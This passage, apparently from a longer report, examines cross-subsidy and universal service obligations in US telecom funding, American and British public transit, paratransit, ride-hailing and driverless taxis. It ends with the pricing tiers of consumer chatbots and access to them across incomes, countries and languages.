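Competing companies can also draw on the fund, as in Armstrong's design, and this caused a problem that his model leaves out. For several years the FCC paid mobile companies the same amount per line as the local telephone company, whatever their own costs. Many rural households kept their landline and bought mobile phones too, so the fund paid more than once for the same home. Payments to these competitors rose from under $20 million in 2001 to more than $1 billion in 2007. The FCC abolished the rule in 2011.

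### The formula and its shrinking base

Companies pay a percentage of what they earn from their customers' interstate and international telephone service. The FCC resets this percentage, called the contribution factor, every quarter:

contribution factor = money needed ÷ assessable revenue

If the programmes need $8 billion a year and companies have $40 billion of assessable revenue, the factor is 20 per cent. If revenue falls to $20 billion and the programmes still need $8 billion, the factor doubles to 40 per cent.

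The FCC adjusts the revenue base before calculating the levy. According to its *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026), the programmes needed $2.003 billion for July to September, and projected revenue was $7.222 billion. Most companies add the charge to their customers' bills and then have to report it as revenue, so the FCC subtracts the $2.003 billion from the base to avoid a levy on the levy. It then takes off 1 per cent for contributions it will never collect. Dividing $2.003 billion by the remaining $5.167 billion gives the announced rate of 38.8 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent without the adjustments.

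The announced factor therefore works like a sales tax added at the till. A company may add a levy of up to $3.88 to a $10 interstate charge, and the full levy would be 28 per cent of the $13.88 the customer pays. Because the FCC subtracts the contributions from the base before calculating the factor, the announced factor also rises faster than the base shrinks. In the example with $8 billion of needs, it would rise from 25 per cent to about 67 per cent, before any allowance for bad debts.

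The contribution factor is 42 per cent for the current quarter, October to December 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4*), up from under 6 per cent in 2000. Neenan (2026), in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*, expects a third consecutive record in January. USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026) puts assessable revenue for the current quarter at $6.91 billion, down more than 4 per cent in three months. With funding needs unchanged, that fall would have raised the factor from 38.8 to about 41 per cent.

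Assessable revenue has fallen by more than 47 per cent since late 2015, according to a news story reposted on longform.social. The fund's spending has also fallen, from a peak of $11.6 billion in 2012 to $8.3 billion in 2023, both in 2023 dollars. *Bridging the Gap* (Dine and Panjwani, 2025) blames the fall in revenue on the design of the base, which includes telephone service but leaves out broadband and mobile data. Customers now spend their money on those services, and so does the fund with much of its own.

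Armstrong and Noam had both warned about the choice of which services such a levy should cover. The United States applied its levy to telephone calls, and customers then moved to services it didn't cover. They moved mostly for reasons unrelated to the levy, but a charge of 42 per cent gives the remaining customers another reason to leave.

### The fund in court

Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, has tried for several years to have the levy struck down. It first argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its power to tax to the FCC with too little guidance, and that the FCC had then handed it on to a private company. The Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, holding that Congress had "sufficiently guided and constrained" the FCC's discretion. The vote was 6–3, with Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and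 Alito dissenting (CCMI, *Battle Over Universal Service Fund Renewed in 2026*, 2026).

The levy is constitutional, but the company that runs it may be unlawful. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit again ruled for Consumers' Research, this time under a 1945 law on government corporations. Clement, who wrote the opinion, said that an agency needs specific permission from Congress to create such a company, and that the FCC never had it. The court threw out the 38.1 per cent factor for the last quarter of 2025. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, point out that companies must keep paying for now, but that the same reasoning would apply to every later factor that someone challenges.

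On November 30, the FCC asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling is due to take effect in the second week of December, which the FCC says could disrupt the fund immediately (Neenan, 2026, *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*). Congress could fix this defect with a short law authorising USAC, but that would not address the shrinking base.

### Whether to widen, replace or end the levy

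Dine and Panjwani, who work at the think tank New America, want the formula to follow the industry's revenue, which today means counting broadband. They argue that the present base is unfair because a small firm that mainly sells telephone service pays on most of its revenue, while a national mobile company pays on a fraction. They also think Congress should decide what universal service requires before arguing about the rate. They note that inflation-adjusted contributions per household have fallen since 2012, but admit that nobody has properly modelled how a levy on broadband would affect bills. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, would rather charge large technology companies, and some proposals would extend a levy to AI firms.

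In *How the Universal Service Fund Can Better Serve Consumers While Spending Less*, Scherer and Kane (2025) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another think tank, propose shrinking the fund and paying for it from general taxes. They argue that customers bear most of any levy on companies, so taxing more industries would only spread the same distortion. They would close the High Cost programme and give low-income households a $30 monthly voucher for any broadband service. They estimate that the vouchers would cost $3.4 billion a year. High Cost and Lifeline together cost $5.4 billion in 2024.

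A separate $42.5 billion federal programme is paying to build the missing rural networks. Scherer and Kane's plan depends on their claim that a company which still cannot cover its running costs should make way for another. Satellite service makes this more plausible than it was ten years ago. But the ITIF voucher is based on users' income, not on how much they cost to serve, so a remote household on a middling income would get nothing and pay whatever the market charged. That is defensible, but it gives up the comparable rural and urban prices that section 254 calls for.

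In *Universal Service Subsidies Have Failed*, Singleton (2025) goes further and urges Congress to end the section 254 subsidies altogether. The paper was written before the Supreme Court ruled, for the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), which favours free markets. Singleton argues that poor mobile customers are paying for wealthy ranchers' broadband, that the fund favours wired networks in places where wireless would be cheaper, and that most of USAC's directors represent groups that receive money from the fund. The complaint about ranchers is fair, because so much of the fund's money is allocated by location. The paper's history is less reliable. Singleton says that local callers subsidised long-distance callers for decades, which is the reverse of the usual account. The rise in telephone subscription after 1984 is also weak support for abolition, because Lifeline and rural support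 were growing at the same time.

### A subsidy that ran out

Paying from general taxes has its own risk, which is that Congress may not renew the money, as happened with the Affordable Connectivity Program. Congress created the programme in 2021 with a one-time appropriation of $14.2 billion. It took $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income households, or up to $75 on tribal lands. By February 2024, when the FCC stopped taking applications because the money was running low, about 23 million households had enrolled. At $30 a month per household, the discounts cost more than $8 billion a year, about as much as the entire Universal Service Fund. Members of both parties backed a bill to add $7 billion, but Congress never passed it. April 2024 was the last month of full payments, and the programme ended on June 1.

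It is harder to say how much good the programme did. In an FCC survey of participants, 68 per cent said that they had previously had unreliable internet service or none at all, and 77 per cent said that losing the discount would make them change their plan or drop the service. People who want to keep a benefit have a reason to answer this way. Figures from the cable company Charter, which had about five million customers in the programme, suggest a milder effect. Charter lost 149,000 internet customers in the second quarter of 2024 and 110,000 in the third, and blamed much of this on the end of the discount. Even if the end of the discount caused all of these losses, they would equal about 5 per cent of Charter's customers in the programme.

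That figure probably understates the harm. Charter made special offers to keep these customers, new subscribers offset some of the departures, and a family that keeps its connection may cut back on something else. Still, the figure suggests that much of the money went to people who would have paid for internet service anyway, so the discount mainly helped with their household budgets.

The ITIF voucher would also be worth $30 a month, and a future Congress could let it lapse in the same way. The Universal Service Fund has kept paying since the 1990s because Congress does not have to vote for it each year, and Singleton objects to it for that reason.

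### The duty to serve anyone who asks

Subsidies give companies a reason to serve costly customers, and state law has traditionally required them to. A provider of last resort, which the industry calls a carrier of last resort, must supply basic telephone service to anyone in its territory who requests it. Many states have relaxed or abolished this duty as customers have moved to mobile phones.

California has kept this duty. In March 2023 AT&T asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to release it from the duty across most of its California territory. It argued that few customers still used its old copper lines, and that people could switch to mobile or internet phone service. Thousands of residents objected. Many lived in hills or forests where mobile signals are poor, and they relied on landlines during wildfires and power cuts.

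The commission rejected the request in June 2024. It found that AT&T had not shown that any other company was willing and able to take over the duty. A mobile company whose map shows coverage in a valley can still refuse a customer there or withdraw later, which a carrier of last resort cannot do. The commission also noted that its rules do not require copper, so AT&T could replace the old wires with fibre and still meet its obligation. It then opened a separate proceeding on whether to change the duty.

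AT&T's costs are still a real difficulty, because poles and cables cost nearly as much to maintain for ten customers as for a hundred. In December 2024 the company told investors it planned to stop running its copper network in most of its territory by the end of 2029, with California as the exception. Where a state has already lifted the duty to serve, no company has to offer the remaining customers a replacement on regulated terms.

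## City transit: commercial routes and the routes left to the public

Some routes in a city transit network earn far more than others, so a rival can take the most profitable passengers without running a whole network. American streetcar companies faced this kind of competition in 1914, when private motorists began picking up passengers at streetcar stops. In 1986 Britain adopted a policy of letting bus companies choose their routes and leaving councils to pay for the rest.

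### The jitneys

According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Will Uber Share the Jitney’s Fate?* (2015), the jitney craze supposedly began in July 1914, when a Los Angeles car salesman, L.R. Draper, noticed a growing crowd waiting for a trolley. He put a sign in his car window offering a three-mile ride for a "jitney", slang for a nickel. Other motorists soon did the same, many of them men who had bought a car and then lost their jobs in a recession. Nobody knows how many jitneys there were. Access Magazine's *Free to Cruise* gives 62,000 for 1915, while Saltzman and Solomon, in *Jitney Operations in the United States*, cite a trade magazine's estimate of 24,000 for 1916, which the magazine reached by doubling its number of subscribers.

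A streetcar ride usually cost a nickel too, regardless of distance, so people making short trips helped pay for those making long ones. The companies' franchises, the contracts that let them run in city streets, typically fixed this fare and required them to serve quiet lines as well as busy ones. Some companies also had to help pay for paving and street lighting, as Econlib notes in discussing research by the economists Ross Eckert and George Hilton. A jitney driver had none of these duties and could work the busiest streets, carry people a mile or two and go home when business was slow.

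Saltzman and Solomon report that in cities such as Detroit and Bridgeport, Connecticut, jitneys took up to half of the rush-hour streetcar passengers on the streets they served. But jitneys carried far more people than the streetcars lost, which suggests that many of their riders were new to transit. Jitneys were not always the cheaper way to provide a ride. Many drivers forgot to budget for wear on their cars and had no money to replace them when they wore out.

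The streetcar companies asked cities for protection from jitneys and mostly got it. New ordinances required jitney drivers to post expensive bonds, or to obtain a franchise for a fixed route by showing that the public needed it. By 1919 few cities had jitneys left. Saltzman and Solomon think the streetcar companies should have responded with better service. That criticism is partly fair, but a company with a fixed fare could not have cut the price of short trips without the city's consent.

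In St. Louis, jitneys known as service cars lasted until the public transit agency bought them out in 1965. A consultant's 1957 survey found that they carried about 70 per cent of midday passengers and half of rush-hour passengers on the routes where they competed. They charged the same 20 cents as the streetcars, came more often and guaranteed everyone a seat. The consultant still recommended banning them, because the transit company needed the busy areas "to average out the thin areas". Saltzman and Solomon point out that the service cars had survived earlier attacks while most of their riders were white, and disappeared once most were black.

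### How American transit became public

Getting rid of the jitneys did not save the streetcar companies. Prices roughly doubled during and after the First World War while many franchises still held the fare at a nickel, and many companies went bankrupt. Streetcar companies then struggled to raise money for new vehicles. By the 1930s half of the trolleys in use were at least twenty years old, and buses were cheaper to buy.

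Most transport historians blame cars and fixed fares more than General Motors for the loss of the streetcars. Slater dismisses the popular story that General Motors destroyed them as "utter nonsense", though a court did convict General Motors and several other firms of conspiring to monopolise the sale of buses and supplies to a chain of transit companies, and fined General Motors $5,000. Historians have not agreed on how much of the decline to attribute to cars and how much to fixed fares. The timing suggests that fixed fares did much of the early damage, before most households had a car, and that cars explain why the passengers never came back. Ridership rose during the Second World War, when petrol was rationed, and then fell by about two-thirds between 1946 and 1970.

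Cities gradually took over the failing companies, with help from federal grants after 1964, and by the 1980s public agencies carried nearly all transit riders. Cities took on the busy routes as well as the quiet ones, but by then even many of the busy ones lost money. Fares have long covered less than half of the agencies' operating costs. As with the post, most of the decline came from people everywhere switching to a substitute, and skimming played a small part.

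### Britain lets operators choose

From 1930, British bus companies needed a licence for each route. The licences protected them from competition, and in return they ran some services at a loss. Savage (1993), in *Deregulation and Privatization of Britain's Local Bus Industry*, reports that in some regions this cross-subsidy exceeded the government subsidy.

The Transport Act 1985 abolished route licences outside London from October 26, 1986. A company could register any route it would run without subsidy and choose its own hours and fares. The council then compared these commercial services with what it thought the area needed and invited bids to run the missing ones. It usually gave the contract to the company that asked for the smallest subsidy. Councils were responsible for filling the gaps but had no fixed standard to meet, since each could decide which services were needed.

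Companies registered much more commercial mileage than councils had expected. The Transport and Road Research Laboratory's *Bus Deregulation in Great Britain* (1987), an early government review, put commercial services at 70 to 80 per cent of the previous mileage. Many companies expected to cut their costs. Some probably also kept loss-making routes to stop rivals from getting a foothold by winning the council contract, so some cross-subsidy survived without any law requiring it.

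Only about 3 per cent of the old mileage disappeared altogether, but the cuts were uneven. Around Newcastle, early-morning mileage fell by a quarter, and some rural areas lost as much where councils would not spend more. Bids for the contracts were low, and in English counties outside the big conurbations, annual support fell from about £95 million to £73 million.

### What tendering revealed and what it broke up

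According to Savage, most operators before the Act could not tell which of their services lost money. Councils paid them a lump sum for the whole network. Tendering put a price on each Sunday or evening bus, and some councils found they had been paying for nearly empty ones for years. Those councils dropped the services, though most could have afforded to keep them.

As with other cross-subsidies, the money had not always gone from rich to poor. In Savage's examples, women shopping at midday subsidised late-night drinkers, and busy routes through poor neighbourhoods subsidised quiet ones in middle-class suburbs.

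Companies could now compete to provide the loss-making services, but often few did. The national average was two or three bids per contract, and Savage cites a review of the major cities in which half of the routes attracted only one bid. A company already running buses nearby often had a large advantage. If the council wanted a commercial route extended by two miles, the company running that route only had to keep its bus going, while a rival had to send one from its own depot. The winning bid was therefore closer to that company's extra cost than to the cost of a stand-alone service.

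It was also hard to separate the loss-making services from the rest of the network. A commercial bus might stop halfway along its old route, or take a short cut that missed a housing estate. The council could try to persuade the company to change its plans, pay it to serve the missing part, or subsidise a second bus along the entire route, which would compete with the commercial one. In Leeds and Plymouth, companies redesigned their networks so thoroughly that finding the gaps became a major task.

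Passengers lost tickets that had been valid on every company's buses, and a second company's buses shortened the wait only for passengers whose tickets were valid on them. Large companies began to sell passes for their own buses alone, which also made it difficult for a small rival to attract regular passengers. When a rival did appear, the established company often flooded the route with extra buses until the newcomer ran out of money, so competition tended to add buses where there were already plenty.

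### Costs, fares and riders, inside and outside London

Outside London, the cost of running a bus for a kilometre fell by roughly 20 per cent. Some of the saving came from smaller buses and much of it from lower pay for drivers, whose wages fell by 15 per cent relative to those of other manual workers between 1986 and 1989. But each bus carried fewer passengers, so the cost per passenger journey fell by only 5 to 10 per cent in most areas. Ridership fell considerably more than changes in fares, service and the long-term trend would predict. Savage suspects that constant changes to routes and the loss of shared tickets drove people away.

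Over three years, fares rose by 25 per cent after inflation in the big conurbations and by about 2 per cent elsewhere. Deregulation itself may not be to blame, because the government cut subsidies at the same time, as Romilly points out in *Subsidy and Local bus service deregulation in Britain*. The Act also banned general subsidies for low fares, which is why fares tripled in Sheffield, where the council had kept them very low.

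In London, by contrast, a public body, London Transport, planned the routes, fares and timetables, and gradually put both profitable and unprofitable routes out to tender. Companies bid on the cost of running the service and handed over the fares, so they had no reason to prefer a busy route to a quiet one. Nobody else was allowed to run a bus alongside them. Each contract attracted about four bids. On average, the winning bids were 11 per cent lower than London Transport's previous operating costs, after allowing for the cost of running the tenders.

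Savage reports cost-benefit estimates by the transport researcher Peter White, who put the net gain from London's reforms at £42 million a year. He estimated that deregulation produced a gain of £10 million a year in the other big conurbations and a loss of £63 million in the rest of the country. Almutairi (2013), in *Evaluating the Long Term Impacts of Transport Policy*, extended the comparison to 2010 and also found gains in London and losses elsewhere, with most of the losses in the first decade. These results depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without the reforms. An earlier version of the modelling showed gains both in London and elsewhere, though the gains per person were five times as large in London.

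In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Bus Services (No. 2) Bill [Lords]*, the transport secretary said that people outside London now made 1.8 billion fewer bus journeys a year than in 1986, a fall of about half. However, Savage assumed that ridership was already falling by 1.5 per cent a year as people bought cars. If that trend had continued, it would have cut ridership by about 44 per cent over the same period. This crude projection suggests that deregulation caused a fairly small part of the decline.

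### The return to franchising

Commercial bus companies have been giving up routes, particularly since the pandemic. In the year to March 2025 they ran 578 million miles outside London without council support, 22 per cent less than before the pandemic, according to the Department for Transport's *Annual bus statistics* (2025). Councils paid for another 125 million miles.

Greater Manchester returned to a planned bus network in stages between September 2023 and January 2025. The public transport authority now sets the routes, fares and timetables, and private companies run the buses under contract. *Delivering Transport for a Global City Region* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that journeys rose over the previous year by 8 to 10 per cent in the areas that changed first, and by 2 to 3 per cent in the area that changed last. In January 2026, 82.7 per cent of buses ran on time, up from 71.9 per cent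 a year earlier.

Vaughan works for the authority, and the main critic, Vidler (2026), heads the bus companies' trade association, so both have an interest in the matter. Vidler notes that the change cost £134 million to set up and that the authority now spends £227 million a year more on buses than it collects in fares. He attributes the better punctuality largely to extra buses, and lists places without franchising, such as Leicester and Norfolk, where ridership grew by more than 20 per cent in two years.

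Manchester does better in more recent figures. Bus journeys in England fell by 2.5 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to Oxfordshire County Council's *Bus passenger journeys in Oxfordshire rise by almost a million last year*. But journeys in Oxfordshire grew by 2.4 per cent without franchising, and Manchester had a £2 fare when the national cap was £3. Cheap fares and additional buses probably explain much of Manchester's growth. Franchising made it easier to provide both across the whole city, but the same spending would have brought some improvement under either system.

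Since December 2024 every local transport authority in England has had the power to franchise its buses, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Bus Services (No. 2) Bill [HL]*. The Bus Services Act followed in October 2025. Bus-News' *UK Bus Services Bill officially made law* (2025) reports that the Act also lets councils set up their own bus companies and makes it harder to cancel routes that councils consider socially necessary.

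Some authorities want franchising because it restores cross-subsidy. An official told MPs that Cambridgeshire and Peterborough decided to franchise its entire area so that profitable town routes could support rural ones (House of Commons Transport Committee, *Buses connecting communities*, 2025). This can work because franchising keeps rivals off the profitable routes. It could also hide the losses again, unless the authority publishes the cost and revenue of each route.

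### Paratransit

Paratransit is expensive for American transit agencies wherever they provide it. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires any agency that runs ordinary local buses to offer this pre-booked service to people whose disability prevents them from using those buses. The vehicle picks them up at or near their door. The rules cover trips within three-quarters of a mile of a bus route, during the same hours as the bus. An agency must accept bookings made the day before, may not ask whether a trip is important, and may charge at most twice the bus fare.

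A 2012 study by the US Government Accountability Office found that the average paratransit trip cost $29.30 to provide in 2010, compared with $8.15 for a trip on ordinary transit. Costs have risen since. Paratransit is expensive mainly because a van typically carries only about two passengers an hour. Agencies pay for most of it from their general budgets.

Several agencies have tried to save money by paying ride-hailing firms, such as Uber and Lyft, to carry some of these passengers. Boston began a trial in 2016 in which the passenger paid the first $2 of a trip and the agency paid up to $13 more. Each trip cost the agency far less than one in its own vans. But passengers took 28 per cent more trips in the early figures, and total costs fell by only about 6 per cent. In a similar trial, New York let 1,200 people order taxis whenever they liked for the price of a subway ride. They travelled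 so much more that in 2019 the agency proposed limiting them to 16 subsidised trips a month.

The extra trips benefited passengers, who could leave when they wanted instead of booking a day ahead and waiting for a van. The increase also suggests that the inconvenience of ordinary paratransit had been keeping demand down. The agencies had in effect been saving money by skimping on service, even if they followed the rules.

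In these trials, the ride-hailing firms mostly carried people who could get into an ordinary car, because few of their drivers have a van with a ramp. People who must stay in their wheelchairs remained with the agency, which still had to keep vans and drivers available for them. This arrangement may reduce total spending, but each remaining van trip is likely to cost more.

### Ride-hailing and driverless taxis

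Studies disagree on whether ride-hailing takes passengers from public transit. Jonathan Hall, Craig Palsson and Joseph Price found in 2018 that Uber's arrival raised ridership at the average American transit agency by about 5 per cent after two years, perhaps because people used Uber to get to stations. In 2019, Michael Graehler, Alex Mucci and Gregory Erhardt estimated that in large cities, bus ridership fell by 1.7 per cent and subway ridership by 1.3 per cent for each year after ride-hailing began. A separate study led by Erhardt estimated that ride-hailing reduced bus ridership in San Francisco by about 10 per cent between 2010 and 2015.

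The later studies are probably a better guide to big cities, because Hall and colleagues used data that ended when ride-hailing was still fairly small, and their average gives much weight to small agencies. A transit agency that loses passengers still has to run the bus, just as the Postal Service still has to cover its routes. But the agency depends less on fares than the streetcar companies did, so it loses a smaller share of its revenue with each passenger.

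Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, now gives more than half a million rides a week. That is about a third of 1 per cent of the number of trips on American public transit, so any national effect on transit must still be tiny. The effect could be larger in the few places where Waymo is concentrated, which by early 2026 were Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. It was also preparing to open in more cities. There is little direct evidence on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. In price comparisons made in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo cost more on average than Uber or Lyft, which suggests that it drew more passengers from them than from buses.

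Waymo chooses which parts of a city to serve and has no duty to cover the rest. Its standard cars have room for a folded wheelchair but no ramp. In some cities, people who need to stay in their wheelchair can use the Waymo app to request an accessible van with a human driver. Federal rules forbid taxi companies from refusing disabled passengers who can use an ordinary car, but they do not require a company with only ordinary cars to buy vehicles with ramps.

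California has addressed this gap for ride-hailing with a small levy. Since 2019, firms such as Uber and Lyft have owed 10 cents a trip towards wheelchair-accessible service, and they can keep some of the money if they provide enough of that service themselves.

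## Consumer chatbots: who pays, who is served free and on what terms

Every week, more than a billion people use ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, and most of them pay nothing. OpenAI has so far served them even though AI companies have no duty to serve anyone and might be expected to leave out people who cannot pay much. The evidence better supports a weaker prediction, that nearly everyone can have a chatbot but the best models and the longest tasks go to people who pay.

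### What each ChatGPT plan includes

Of OpenAI's models, Luna is the smallest, Sol is larger and Astra is the most capable. ChatGPT also includes agents, which are models that work through long jobs by themselves. The two main ones are Codex, for writing software, and Work, for jobs such as research and presentations.

| Plan | Monthly price in the US | Model for chat | Agent tasks | Advertisements |
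|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | Limited | In some countries |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | Limited | In some countries |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | Larger allowance, including Astra | None |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol, plus GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra | Largest allowances | None |

The table lists models according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, which show that GPT-6 Luna came to the two cheapest plans in October 2026. In early December, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna.

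Since August, text chat has been unlimited on both Free and Go, subject to safeguards against abuse. The $8 therefore mainly buys higher limits on images, file uploads and data analysis, and a longer memory, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*. Go was a better deal in January, when OpenAI advertised ten times as many messages as on the free plan.

The most expensive plan adds a faster mode for agent work, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Voice chat also varies by plan. OpenAI says that since September, Plus and Go subscribers have both had up to three hours a day, but Plus uses the full voice model and Go uses a smaller one.

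Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also have free versions, plans at about $20 and much more expensive plans for heavy users. Google brought a $7.99 plan to the United States in January 2026, almost exactly the price of ChatGPT Go. Claude carries no advertising. eMarketer's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* (2026) reports that Anthropic gets about 80 per cent of its revenue from business customers, compared with about 40 per cent at OpenAI, so Anthropic has less need to make money from the general public.

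### Most users pay nothing

In early 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. Even if all the paying users used ChatGPT every week, about 93 per cent of weekly users paid nothing.

The total has grown since. OpenAI announced a billion active users on July 31, but CTV News pointed out that the figure covered all the company's products. A month later, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gave the same figure for ChatGPT's weekly users.

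OpenAI also expected many subscribers to move to a cheaper plan. According to eMarketer, it forecast at the start of the year that its $8 Go plan would grow 36-fold to 112 million users in 2026, while its $20 Plus plan would shrink by 80 per cent to 9 million. The forecast may have been too optimistic, since OpenAI went on to miss several revenue goals. Still, a company trying to get rid of low payers would be unlikely to plan for such a shift from Plus to Go.

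Chatbots differ from the post in what makes a customer expensive to serve. A ranch is expensive because of its location, whereas a chatbot user is expensive mainly because of how much computing they use, and the heaviest users are often subscribers. People on low incomes are less lucrative than other users, but they are not much more expensive to serve.

### Why a company serves people who do not pay

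A free user probably costs very little to serve. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by the economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, reports that about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is about 26 each per week, or 1,340 a year.

The computing cost of an answer rises with the number of tokens, the short words or pieces of longer ones that models process. In August 2025 OpenAI charged software developers 25 cents per million tokens read and $2 per million tokens written for GPT-5 mini, a small model. Suppose a model reads 2,000 tokens of conversation for each message and writes a reply of 400. At those prices, each answer costs 0.13 cents and a year of use costs about $1.70.

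This estimate is rough. Developers' prices may include a profit margin, which would make the true cost lower. Web searches, images and longer reasoning would make it higher. The estimate also leaves out the cost of training, which OpenAI would have to do for its paying customers anyway. In the terms of Faulhaber's test, the incremental cost of free users is small.

Advertising now covers some of the cost of free service. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. It places them below ChatGPT's answers and says they do not influence those answers. By August 31, the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, or slightly less than $1 a year per weekly user. On these figures, advertising may already pay for a good part of the free text chat, though probably not all of it.

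Advertising is still a small business for OpenAI, whose total revenue had reached an annual rate of $40 billion by July, according to the research firm Sacra. In April, OpenAI expected to earn $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. To reach that figure, it would have to earn advertising revenue at about six times the August rate for the rest of the year. OpenAI forecasts that advertising will provide 36 per cent of its revenue by 2030.

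Free users can also become more valuable over time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* reports that six months after joining, people send about 50 per cent more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. Some will upgrade, and others will ask their employers for it. OpenAI tells investors and customers that people who know ChatGPT from home bring that familiarity to work. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) explains that OpenAI also trains its models on free users' conversations unless they opt out.

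Competition also gives companies a reason to keep serving free users. Someone who runs out of messages on one chatbot can open another in a few seconds and may keep using it. If OpenAI dropped its free users, it would lose a large part of its future market to Google.

### What paying buys

The August update that made free chat unlimited also widened the difference between plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* pointed out that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. A "Think" button gives Luna more time but does not switch to a better model. A year earlier, free users could get one answer a day from the reasoning version of GPT-5.

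OpenAI objected that Luna was better than the model free users had before. That is true, but it does not contradict the complaint, because free users also lost access to the best service.

The gap between free and paid service looks modest on short factual questions. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an evaluation on financial, medical and legal questions in which answers with at least one factual error were 62 per cent less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with an older model, and 68 per cent less common with Sol. For every 100 faulty answers from the older model, Luna would give 38 and Sol 32, so a free user would see about a fifth more faulty answers than a subscriber.

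The gap is wider for agents. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. Among its consumer plans, only Pro includes them. A free user who has been refused a benefit can get a decent explanation of how to appeal, while a Pro subscriber might have an agent collect the documents, draft the appeal and watch for the reply. But the $20 Plus plan already provides a good deal of this, since its agent tools include Astra. The sharpest division is probably between people who pay $20 and people who pay $8 or nothing.

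Companies sometimes make a cheap service worse on purpose. In 1849 the French engineer Jules Dupuit argued that railways left third-class carriages without roofs to frighten second-class passengers out of travelling third, not to save the cost of a roof. Some limits on free chatbots may have the same purpose, but larger models and long agent tasks use more computing, so cost explains at least part of the difference between free and paid service. Such limits also differ somewhat from skimping in Ellis's sense, in which hospitals give worse care to patients who are more expensive to treat.

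### Use by income and country

Poorer countries are taking up chatbots quickly from a low base. Chatterji and colleagues found that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But in its September 2025 *Economic Index* report, Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent more income per person had about 0.7 per cent more Claude use per person.

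A Microsoft report from January 2026, which covers AI tools more broadly, estimated that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the "Global North" used them in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the "Global South". Six months earlier, the figures were 22.9 and 13.1 per cent. The gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but both shares grew by about 8 per cent.

Within the United States, ChatGPT use also varies with education and household income. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 18 per cent of adults with no more than a high-school education had ever used ChatGPT, compared with about half of those with a degree. In another Pew survey that year, 62 per cent of teenagers in households earning $75,000 or more used it, compared with 52 per cent in poorer households.

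Price can't explain much of these differences, because the basic service is free. Some people may not trust chatbots or see a use for them. In poor countries, many people cannot use even a free chatbot because they cannot get online. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025 and that 23 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet.

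Price matters much more for the better plans. At $240 a year, Plus costs about 0.3 per cent of average income per person in the United States and about 9 per cent in India. OpenAI launched Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, about $4.50, and that November began giving new Indian subscribers a free year. This made higher limits affordable for many more people, but Go does not include the larger models.

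### Languages that use more tokens

The software that splits text into tokens works best on the languages most common in its training data. A common English word is usually a single token, while a word in a less common language may become several, so the model has more to process for the same meaning. In 2023 Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the number of tokens in translations of the same text could differ by a factor of up to 15.

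Companies have reduced the problem for some widely spoken languages. In May 2024 OpenAI published a comparison of its old and new ways of splitting text into tokens. A short greeting that had taken 27 tokens in English and 145 in Gujarati now took 24 and 33, so the Gujarati version went from more than five times as many tokens as the English to about 1.4 times as many.

Other languages still do badly. In *The Token Tax* (2025), Jessica Lundin and colleagues tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. The models were less accurate in languages that needed more tokens per word. Splitting words into more tokens may not be the whole cause, since such languages also tend to have less text for models to learn from.

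Free users don't pay by the token, but they can still get less from a chatbot if their language takes more tokens. Each ChatGPT conversation has a maximum length, after which the user must start a new one. In a language that takes twice as many tokens as English, the conversation reaches that limit after about half as much has been said. OpenAI also measures subscribers' allowances for agent work in tokens, so a $20 subscription probably buys less work in Amharic than in English.

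Users in poor countries also bring in less advertising revenue. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and less than $6 in Asia and the Pacific. If ChatGPT's advertising revenue follows the same pattern, a speaker of a token-heavy language in a poor country will cost OpenAI slightly more to serve than an American user and earn it far less. OpenAI would have the strongest reason to neglect these users. So far, however, it has kept expanding in such markets, and in August it opened its advertising system to businesses in India, the Middle East and North Africa.

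### Conversations without advertisements

OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, under rules it set out in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It also shows no ads to users it believes are under 18.

Free conversations on these subjects presumably cost OpenAI money without earning any advertising revenue, though OpenAI does not publish costs by topic. A worried person may also write at length and ask ChatGPT to think for longer, which would make the conversation more expensive than most.

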